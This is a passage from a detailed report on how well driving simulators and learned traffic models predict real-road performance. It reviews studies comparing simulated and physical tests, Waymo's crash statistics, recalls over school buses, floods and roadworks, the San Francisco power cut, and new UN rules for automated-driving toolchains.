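The same test results fit all three rows, and running more simulations would not show which is right. If the real share is known, though, the method saves a lot of work. With a share of 1 in 10,000, a tester who sampled scenes at their natural frequency would need about 5 million to see 100 such crashes.

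Even without a crash, 500 ordinary scenes leave the estimate uncertain. A car that crashed in 0.6% of such scenes would have a 5% chance of completing all 500 without a crash, and 0.6% is 300 times the middle estimate in the table. To rule out an ordinary crash rate above 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 150,000 ordinary scenes without a crash. The cut-ins also have to be representative. If the generator mostly produces gaps of five metres and real drivers usually leave more, the 20% crash rate is too high even when the overall share of cut-ins is correct.

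If a real situation never appears in the test, its crashes are missing from the estimate, and weighting the other situations differently cannot correct for that. A situation that appears in the test but never happens on real roads does no harm if the tester recognises it and gives it a weight of zero.

None of these methods supplies the real frequencies of the scenes it generates. STRIVE searches for collisions instead of sampling scenes with known probabilities, so even q is unknown, and its attacking car no longer follows the distribution that might have served as an estimate of p. ECoSim's rare scenes make up 0.1% of a dataset, but its makers selected the data for interesting moments, so that share is not the frequency on real roads. For HDSim, surveys could give the share of drivers who are drunk, but not how often a drunk driver makes a particular mistake. The frequencies have to come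 from observation, as with NeuralNDE, whose developers tuned its crash rate to match police reports.

How often a scene occurs also matters when a developer decides how to fix a fault. Rempe and colleagues retuned their driving program on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenes. Its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in unseen generated scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary ones. At these rates, the new settings prevent more collisions than they cause only if scenes like the generated ones make up more than about 7.5% of driving, which seems unlikely for near-crashes. They then gave the program a second group of settings and a classifier that switches to them when the traffic looks dangerous. With this change, the collision rate was 54.3% in the generated scenes and stayed at the original 4.6% in the ordinary ones.

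## Comparisons of simulated tests with real driving

Software can pass a simulated test but fail on the road, which gives engineers false confidence, or fail in simulation but pass on the road, in which case they may spend weeks on a fault that does not exist. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the reality gap, which is the difference between something simulated and its real counterpart. It divides a test setup into six components, each of which can be real or simulated.

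| Component | What it covers | Studies that used a fully real reference for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road and conditions such as weather | 141 |
| Actors | Other road users and their behaviour | 112 |
| Perception | What the sensors deliver to the software | 112 |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position and motion | 67 |
| Actuation | Steering, braking, throttle and vehicle dynamics | 64 |
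| Control | The onboard computer and the driving software | 54 |

The last column counts recorded driving as real driving, so many of these studies involved no new driving. A learned traffic model simulates only the other road users. If a car does worse on the road than in simulation, the cause may be the simulated traffic, but it may equally be a camera that captures less than the simulated one or brakes that respond more slowly.

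### What the 235 studies compared

Of the 235 studies, 50 deal with the realism of traffic, second only to the 56 on camera perception. More than half, 132, include a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Some of these comparisons involve no driving software, such as those of a simulated lidar scan with a real one, or of simulated speeds with recorded speeds. In 89 of the 235 studies, the researchers did not test any driving function.

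Lambertenghi and colleagues list the studies in each category, and the overlap between their lists gives a narrower count. Of the 50 studies on traffic realism, 31 include a direct or matched comparison. Ten of these used a full-size vehicle, and only one of the ten reported a safety outcome such as collisions, time to collision or the share of tests passed. The comparisons may concern a component other than traffic, because many studies had several aims.

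The studies also differ in what they measure. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four families of metrics: sensor data, the behaviour of the driving software, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies used metrics from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Using several families does not show that a difference in one causes a difference in another. A simulated image can differ from a real one without changing how the car drives, and the car can drive differently without changing the test result.

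Small differences between simulation and reality can change a test's result if the car is close to the pass mark. Suppose a test requires a car to stop at least one metre short of an obstacle, and the simulated camera delivers its images a tenth of a second sooner than the real one. At 15 m/s, the real car travels an extra 1.5 metres before it brakes, so a car that stops two metres short in simulation will stop half a metre short on the track and fail. A large error in the colour of the road surface, however, might not affect the result.

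Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that realistic content in a simulator does not show that simulated and physical tests give the same result. A car can pass in a simulator with a laser-scanned street and traffic copied from recordings, and still fail on the real street. The warning also applies to the realism scores of learned traffic models, which compare simulated motion with recorded motion and do not measure whether a car passes or fails a test.

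The review covers peer-reviewed papers in English published since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports. Companies that run large test fleets may have made closer comparisons without publishing them.

### The same software in simulation and on a track

The most direct evidence comes from running the same driving software through matching scenarios in simulation and in a physical car. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020, and their measures included collisions and the distance between the simulated and real paths.

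Many studies combine a real car with virtual traffic. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe one example, in which Tettamanti and colleagues drove a real vehicle inside a microscopic traffic simulation and compared its behaviour with that of a fully simulated vehicle making the same manoeuvres. *Sim-on-Wheels* and *AD-VILS* also pair a physical vehicle with simulated road users. These tests can reveal errors in the simulated steering, brakes or computer timing, but not in the traffic, because the traffic is simulated whether or not the car is real.

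Other researchers use scale models, which are cheap and can crash safely. *Mind the Gap!*, by Stocco and colleagues, compares a small physical vehicle with its digital twin, a simulated copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this and a later study with a small vehicle as evidence that failures found in simulation may recur only partly on the physical vehicle. They also caution that results from scale models may not hold for full-size cars.

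Comparing overall pass rates is not enough. In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 100 scenarios both in simulation and on a track.

| | Passed on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 80 | 10 |
| Failed in simulation | 10 | 0 |

The simulation and the track test both have a 90% pass rate, and they agree in 80 of the 100 scenarios. But the simulation misses all ten failures on the track and reports ten that do not happen there. Two unrelated tests with these pass rates would agree slightly more often, in 82 scenarios on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full table and to separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. Only eight of the studies they reviewed report a pass rate or how often a human had to take over. Four of those eight include a matched comparison, three with full-size vehicles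 and one with a scale model.

United Nations guidelines for assessing automated vehicles recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones, and asking developers to justify any conclusion beyond the scenarios they compared. The European crash-testing organisation Euro NCAP also combines virtual tests with physical verification, but it allows the virtual car to have idealised perception, so a car that qualifies this way may still overlook a pedestrian in poor light.

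A simulator can be useful even if its results are biased, provided they rise and fall with the real ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses this to estimate real performance from a small number of physical tests. The standard form of the method, called a control variate, is

estimate = R − β (Sₚ − Sₐ)

*R* is the average real result over the paired scenarios, which were tested both in simulation and in real driving. *Sₚ* is the average simulated result over the same scenarios, and *Sₐ* is the average over a much larger number of simulated scenarios of the same mix. If the paired scenarios happened to be harder than usual, *Sₚ* differs from *Sₐ*, and the formula adjusts *R* for the difference. β depends on how strongly the real and simulated results vary together.

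With the best choice of β and a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 physical tests are as informative as 526 would be without simulation, and at 0.5 they are as informative as 133. In the invented table the correlation is −0.11, so simulation would add almost nothing. Developers can only measure the correlation with paired tests, and they have to measure it again if they change the traffic model.

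### Simulated and real traffic at one roundabout

A second kind of comparison leaves out the tested car and checks whether simulated traffic as a whole has the same statistics as real traffic. Yan and colleagues did this for NeuralNDE, the Ann Arbor roundabout model described earlier, and unusually they compared crashes as well as ordinary driving. The value of each comparison depends on how the model came to match the real figure.

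| Quantity | Source of the match |
|---|---|
| Speeds, and distances between vehicles | Learned from recordings of the site |
| Gap and speed of oncoming traffic when a driver yields | Learned from recordings of the site |
| Crash rate | Tuned to the real rate |
| Types of crash | Tuned to police reports from 2016 to 2020 |
| Severity of crashes | Not tuned directly |
| Near misses | Not tuned directly |

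The model predicts the vehicles' positions every 0.4 seconds and lets some of the predicted crashes happen, while a second network prevents the rest. Yan and colleagues set the probability of letting a crash happen in two stages. They first used one value for all crashes and repeatedly adjusted it:

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

If accepting 10% of predicted crashes gave 2.42 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, twice the real rate of 1.21, the next acceptance probability would be 5%. The second stage multiplied the acceptance probability for each type of crash by that type's share of real crashes and divided it by its share of simulated crashes. If rear-end collisions made up 60% of the simulated crashes but 30% of the real ones, the simulator would accept half as many of them. After this procedure, any traffic model that produced enough crashes of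 each type could match the real crash rate and mix of types, even if the events leading up to the crashes were unrealistic.

Crash severity is a better test. Yan and colleagues calculated it from the change in each vehicle's speed on impact, which depends on how fast the simulated vehicles were going and how they collided. The calculated severities agreed well with the injuries in police reports. Tuning the types of crash probably helped, since a side-on crash tends to injure people more than a sideswipe, but the tuning did not set the vehicles' speeds.

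The near-miss comparison used two measures. The first was the distance between vehicles less than 10 metres apart. The second was post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a 1.3-metre square of the roundabout and another entering it. The simulated distributions of both measures closely matched the recordings. The model also reproduced speeds and yielding far better than the rule-based simulator SUMO.

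The behaviour network reproduced normal driving well on its own, but adding the network that steers vehicles apart reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. A traffic model tested only on speeds and distances could therefore appear accurate and still have a crash rate hundreds of times too high.

All the Ann Arbor comparisons use the site that supplied the training data. They show that NeuralNDE can reproduce traffic at that roundabout, but not that it could predict traffic at another. Yan and colleagues also trained and tested a model on an open dataset of drone recordings from a roundabout in Aachen, Germany. This did not test whether a model trained at one site works at another, and they compared only normal driving. In a third experiment, they joined a roundabout to a four-way stop. The reference traffic came from the simulator SUMO, so the good match shows that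 a learned model can imitate another simulator.

None of these comparisons includes a car run by driving software. Yan and colleagues note that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle, which would make even accurate statistics of human traffic misleading. A direct check would send the same automated car through the real and the simulated roundabout and compare how often other drivers cut in or brake hard. Crashes are too rare to compare this way, because at the real rate of 1.21 per 10,000 kilometres, ten crashes would take about 83,000 kilometres of driving inside the roundabout.

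### Rendered sensor data and driving decisions

Models that take camera images as input need a simulator that can render those images. *RealEngine* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs streets from nuPlan recordings, inserts three-dimensional models of vehicles, and renders camera images and lidar. It redraws the view whenever the tested car leaves the recorded path. Compared with the real images from six recorded sequences, its camera images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 29.7 decibels, while three earlier methods had ratios of 26.0 to 28.3. These ratios correspond to a typical pixel error of about 3% of the full brightness range for *RealEngine* and roughly 4% to 5% for the earlier methods.

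To check whether driving software would drive the same way in simulation, testers can give it the real image and the simulated one and compare its decisions. This is a better test than measuring pixel error. An error of 3% spread evenly across an image is probably harmless, but the same average error could come from a missing cyclist.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) study how publicly released driving models cope with a new vehicle in a new city, using 13.2 kilometres of downtown driving that they recorded. Their simulator uses OmniDreams, a generative model that produces the front-camera view. When generated images replaced real ones, the position where a released driving program planned to be four seconds later changed by a median of 0.15 metres, and its decision to go or stop was the same for 99.0% of images.

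That is close agreement, though the median does not measure the worst cases. The program makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds, so a four-second test contains about seven decisions. If disagreements over going or stopping were independent of each other, about 7% of tests would contain at least one such disagreement.

Zhu and colleagues also ran two driving programs with different detectors, which are software that finds vehicles in camera images. The detectors had learned from images taken by cameras mounted at other heights and angles, and two of them worked poorly on the new car until the researchers adapted them. The accuracy column gives each detector's mean average precision for vehicles, from 0 to 1. The other columns give the share of 16-second simulations in which the tested car caused a collision.

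| Detections given to the driving program | Accuracy | Collisions, PDM-Closed | Collisions, Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference positions, no detector | | 6.9% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, as released | 0.029 | 25.8% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Autoware's detector, as released | 0.204 | 19.9% | 26.9% |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 12.7% | 27.2% |
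| Sparse4D, as released | 0.346 | 17.0% | 31.0% |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 15.2% | 27.3% |

Replacing the reference positions with the worst detector's output nearly quadrupled collisions for PDM-Closed, the rule-based program, and even the best detector's output almost doubled them. Diffusion Planner, however, had slightly fewer collisions with four of the six detector versions than with the reference positions, and doubling the accuracy of Autoware's detector made no difference. An error in one component can therefore greatly change the results for one driving program and hardly affect another.

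The nuPlan experiments described earlier leave out errors in perception, because they give the driving program the positions of other vehicles directly. Such errors can double or triple a program's collisions, whereas changing the traffic in the nuPlan experiments often changed a score by a few points.

Zhu and colleagues run the adapted Autoware detector on their vehicle, but their accuracy figures come from recordings and their collision figures from simulation, so the study does not make a matched comparison of simulated and physical driving.

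### When one simulated test agrees with another

Open-loop tests are much easier to run than closed-loop tests, so developers would like to know whether the two produce the same results. If they do, open-loop tests can replace closed-loop ones. But even when they agree, they may both predict results on the road poorly, because two simulations can share the same error.

Jiang and colleagues tested four camera-based driving programs both ways on 14 sequences. In the first closed-loop test, the other road users repeated their recorded paths. In the second, the researchers inserted vehicles that blocked the lane, braked suddenly or cut in. In the third, several copies of the same program shared the road. The scores run from 0 to 100.

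| Program | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, inserted hazards | Closed loop, copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 59.6 | 47.5 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| VAD | 66.1 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 28.8 |
| TransFuser | 69.1 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 55.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | 69.5 | 61.3 | 53.8 | 51.9 |

Every program scored 8 to 13 points lower in closed loop with replayed traffic than in the open-loop test, but the ranking stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues found that successive plans were often inconsistent, so errors accumulated until the car left the road. The ranking changed with hazards or interacting cars, where VAD fell from third place to last. With so few scenes, one collision in 14 scenes can change a program's average by up to 7 points, but VAD's fall of 24 points in the last column is too large for one or two collisions to explain.

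Zhu and colleagues found a case where open-loop and closed-loop tests gave opposite results. They trained a released driving program further in several ways and scored each version in open loop and in 90 four-second closed-loop simulations with replayed traffic. They chose half of the simulated scenes because the original program had failed them in open loop, so the rates are weak evidence of performance in ordinary driving.

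| Version of the program | Open-loop score | Success in closed loop | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Trained on local human driving | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| The same, then rewarded for good planned paths | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| The same, then rewarded for good driving in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| The same, then rewarded for good driving with recorded images | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

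The last three versions all started from the program trained on local driving. The one with the highest open-loop score had the lowest success rate and the most collisions. Its plans tended to begin about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was travelling. Such a difference barely affects the open-loop score, which changed by less than 0.001 when Zhu and colleagues made the start of the human driver's path 1 m/s faster. In closed loop, the car carries out the start of each plan before making a new one, so it speeds up each time. After seven plans it could be about 5 m/s too fast.

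On scenes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from nuPlan recordings, the same reward for planned paths raised both the open-loop score, from 0.862 to 0.880, and closed-loop success, from 88.3% to 89.6%, so the conflict did not recur. How well an open-loop test can substitute for a closed-loop one therefore depends on the scenes and on how the developer trained the program.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a test that needed less computation and would match the closed-loop results more closely. They kept the recorded camera images but updated the car's own position and speed according to its plans. They compared the released program with each of two versions trained on rewards for planned paths, using the scenes where one succeeded and the other failed. The new test scored the successful version higher in 73% of these scenes in one comparison and 69% in the other. The ordinary open-loop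 score did so in 43% and 49%, no better than chance.

The closed-loop simulation used as the standard here also replays the recorded movements of other road users, so neither test includes their reactions to the automated vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that the same problem arises when simulators are combined, because tests that share modelling errors are not independent evidence and can agree with each other without agreeing with physical results.

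### Separating the traffic model from the rest of the gap

None of these comparisons shows how much the traffic model contributes to differences between simulated and real test results. Yan and colleagues compared traffic without a tested car. Zhu and colleagues tested driving programs among replayed vehicles, with no traffic model, as did Jiang and colleagues in their main comparison. ReactSim-Bench measured how learned traffic responds to a tested car, but only in simulation. Track tests with virtual traffic vary the car but keep the traffic simulated.

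A researcher would have to replace the simulated components one at a time to isolate the traffic model's contribution. The failure rates in this example are invented.

| Setup | Tested car | Sensor data about other vehicles | Behaviour of other vehicles | Failures per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Simulated | Simulated | Traffic model | 6 |
| Real car with virtual traffic | Real | Simulated | Traffic model | 10 |
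| Real car with robot vehicles | Real | Real | Traffic model | 12 |
| Real car with human drivers | Real | Real | People | 15 |

In the third setup, the traffic model steers physical vehicles on a track, so the tested car's sensors detect real vehicles that behave like simulated ones. The total gap is nine failures, of which four come from the car, two from the sensors and three from the behaviour of the traffic.

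The split may depend on the order of the replacements. For example, the real camera might recognise a vehicle slightly late, and human drivers might sometimes brake harder than simulated ones. Neither difference might cause a crash unless the other is also present. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend experiments that vary the differences separately and together. Human drivers on a test track also know they are in an experiment, which may make them more careful than drivers on a public road.

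None of the studies described here examines the effect of training on a single dataset by training traffic models on different datasets, testing the same driving software with each, and then measuring how that software does in physical traffic. The transfer experiments described earlier change the training data but are run only in simulation, and the track tests, which use a physical car, do not compare training datasets.

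An experiment could combine the two by training one traffic model on recordings from the test city and another on recordings from elsewhere, then using each to predict how often the tested car will fail among human drivers in a set of scenarios. If the models predicted failure rates of 10% and 20%, about 70 physical runs would usually be enough to tell which was closer. If they predicted 1% and 2%, it would take about 800. Crashes in ordinary driving are far rarer, and no test track could supply enough runs, so the comparison would have to use more frequent events, such as near misses or hard braking.

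## Evidence from automated vehicles in public service

Automated cars in public service drive millions of miles, so their records can reveal failures too rare to appear in any track test. The fullest public records come from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Its cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The records show how often the cars crash and which situations they handle badly, but they seldom show what the company had simulated beforehand.

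### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) simulated 72 fatal crashes as they had happened, then reran each one with a simulated Waymo car in place of one vehicle. Waymo published the study as *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*. The crashes came from a census covering 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. For many two-vehicle crashes, the researchers ran one version with the Waymo car replacing the vehicle that started the conflict and another with it replacing the vehicle that had to respond. There were 91 simulations in total, 52 of which replaced the vehicle that started the conflict, according to Safe Car News' *Waymo simulates how autonomous cars prevent fatal collisions*, which reprints Waymo's account.

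In Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the simulated car avoided all the crashes in the first role without any emergency manoeuvre. In the other 39 simulations, it avoided 32 crashes (82%). In the remaining seven, it either had a less severe collision or was hit from behind by another vehicle.

The first result probably depends little on how well the simulator models other drivers. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not start most such crashes, whatever other drivers do. The second result depends on exact timing, and a reconstruction only estimates how the vehicles moved. If the other driver actually pulled out half a second earlier, a Waymo car travelling at 15 m/s would have been 7.5 metres further back at that moment, which can turn a crash into a miss. With only 39 simulations, the 82% also has a wide margin of error, roughly 67% to 91%.

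The study includes only crashes that human drivers had, so its reconstructions will not reveal mistakes that the software might make but people rarely do. A follow-up by Waymo, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, tested a model of an attentive human driver in the responding role in the same kind of crash. The model approaches each conflict exactly as the Waymo car does, so the comparison isolates how well each avoids the collision from then on. This makes for a fairer comparison, but the follow-up still uses only crashes that human drivers had.

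### Crash rates on the road

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, by several measures. The first and last rows of the table come from work by Kusano and colleagues that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises. The insurance figures come from the paper on liability pricing.

| What the study compared | Miles driven by Waymo | Result relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
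| Crashes reported to police | 7.1 million | 55% lower |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% lower |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% lower |
| Insurance claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% lower |
| Eleven types of crash | 56.7 million | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |

The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent car models that have modern driver assistance, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. Waymo's use of newer cars therefore explains little of the difference. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's own later figures of 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo employees wrote some of these comparisons, but crash reports and insurance claims agree, so the overall direction of the results is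 unlikely to be wrong.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* examines which types of crash are common among all the companies that report to the US road safety regulator, an approach that needs no mileage figures. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

### Why a good record does not validate a simulator

A company with a poor simulator could still have a low crash rate. Track tests and drives with a human at the wheel also catch faults, and the company can keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly.

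To test a simulator against real driving, its developer has to record a prediction beforehand. Suppose the simulator predicts 30 injury crashes in the next 50 million miles. If the prediction is right, the count will usually fall between 20 and 41, so a count of 60 would be strong evidence against it. A count of 32 would be only weak support if the previous year's crash rate also suggested about 30. A correct prediction is stronger evidence when past rates are a poor guide, for instance before the company opens in a new city or installs a major software release.

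Scanlon and colleagues' 2021 study estimated how many human drivers' crashes Waymo's software would avoid. Waymo published it before most of the fleet's driving took place, so it resembles a prediction of how often the fleet would crash. But the study did not predict that rate, and the software has changed since.

Even 200 million miles is little data for estimating the rate of fatal crashes. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous automated fleet would have a 14% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash.

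### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

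Waymo's software had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a Waymo vehicle was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the vehicle as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, and decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

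NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week that autumn. The 12 citations span seven weeks, so Waymo received roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A fault this rare per mile barely affects an average crash rate, but it may occur in a large share of encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA therefore asked for the number of such encounters per car.

After the correction, a Waymo car still drove past a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, which had not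 yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

Waymo wrote in the recall filing that the correction had passed validation, but did not say whether that validation included simulation. If it did, the later incidents might be a case of software that passed in simulation and failed on the road. They might also have other causes, as the wrong answer from Michigan suggests. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to the incidents and to hand over the documents, but the request does not show what Waymo had simulated before the August release.

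There is no proof that gaps in training data caused the fault. School buses stop on ordinary streets every school day, so Waymo's logs probably contain many examples. Waymo attributes the fault to two parts of the software that worked badly together after an update. Even log replay might have exposed the fault, because the bus stands still and nobody has to react to the tested car.

The format of a log could still limit what a model learns from it. Argoverse 2's motion records, for example, do not include whether a school bus has its stop arm out, so a traffic model trained only on such records cannot distinguish cars waiting for the bus from cars in an ordinary queue.

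### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections.

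Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

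The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported after a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars had got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

In a hypothetical example, ten assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive every minute, the backlog reaches 150 cars after half an hour, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. Each car may have handled its intersection as designed. Simulating one tested car for eight seconds, or even a minute, cannot reveal this failure. The developer would have to simulate hundreds of cars sharing the same assistants over several hours.

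Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a district as without power so that its cars send fewer requests. It does not describe earlier simulations in either account of the power cut. A public dataset would probably contain few dark signals, by the same calculation as for other rare events. But Waymo's cars had coped with smaller outages and crossed thousands of dark signals that day, which suggests that the main problem was the number of simultaneous requests rather than a lack of training examples.

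### Floods and roadworks

Two recalls in 2026 involved road conditions that may be scarcer in logs. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While working on a permanent remedy, it restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads were at risk of flooding.

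Two months earlier, Waymo had included a flooded cul-de-sac among its examples of scenes its World Model could generate. This does not show that engineers had tested the software in a flood, or had done so at 40 mph, and the recall filing contains no information on either.

The other recall covered 3,871 vehicles and concerned roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five that did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Waymo, the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving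 again, updated the software in June and resumed freeway service on 25 June.

Five failures in one day and seven in another are unlikely to be independent, because all the cars run similar software and a closure that misleads one will probably mislead the next. A crash estimate that treats each car's failures as independent would understate how many can happen together. These failures also depended on signs and cones, which a traffic model does not control. As with the school buses, Waymo's filing does not describe any simulation, so it does not connect the failures to the data that trained Waymo's simulator.

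### What regulators require of a simulator

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

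Under the proposed technical regulation, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer has to present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, supported by virtual, track and road tests. It also has to monitor its vehicles in service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, explains that simulation toolchains, the programs used for virtual tests, must be credible and well understood. Authorities can inspect the evidence and demand further tests.

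An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote called for manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to a European Commission proposal from April, authorities may also run their own confirmatory tests virtually, and these tests are expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. The European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles also include criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains.

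Neither Sidley's analysis nor the GlobalAutoRegs summaries list a separate requirement for evidence about the traffic model or its training data. A duty to identify a toolchain's limitations could cover both. For example, a manufacturer might have to disclose that its simulated drivers learned only from recordings in Phoenix. But a manufacturer might try to satisfy the duty with matched physical tests of braking and steering, which don't test how other drivers behave. What manufacturers have to show will depend largely on what assessors ask for. A UN guidance document on interpreting the rules was due for further review in September 2026.

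Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* states that Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027 and requires evidence of coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it would benefit from a strict reading of the regulation. Coverage here probably means the share of the car's intended operating conditions that the tests include. A manufacturer could test every type of junction in a city and still use simulated drivers that never do anything unusual.

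### What companies disclose

Most published experiments on learned traffic simulators used public datasets, while operators such as Waymo have far larger private ones. Waymo's simulator may therefore include many behaviours that models trained on public data lack. It may also have gaps that outsiders cannot detect, because Waymo has not published a test of its simulated drivers against real traffic in a city excluded from their training data.

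Recall filings are a poor substitute because they describe faults that a company found on the road, not those that simulation caught in time. They therefore cannot show what share of faults simulation catches. Waymo also left the cause field blank in all three filings, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form. After the power cut, a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argued that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

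At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo treated the number of stopped cars as confidential. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo's representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed 1,593 stops, but reserved the right to keep the same data confidential in its quarterly reports. Without a figure for an ordinary day, outsiders cannot tell how many of those stops the power cut caused.
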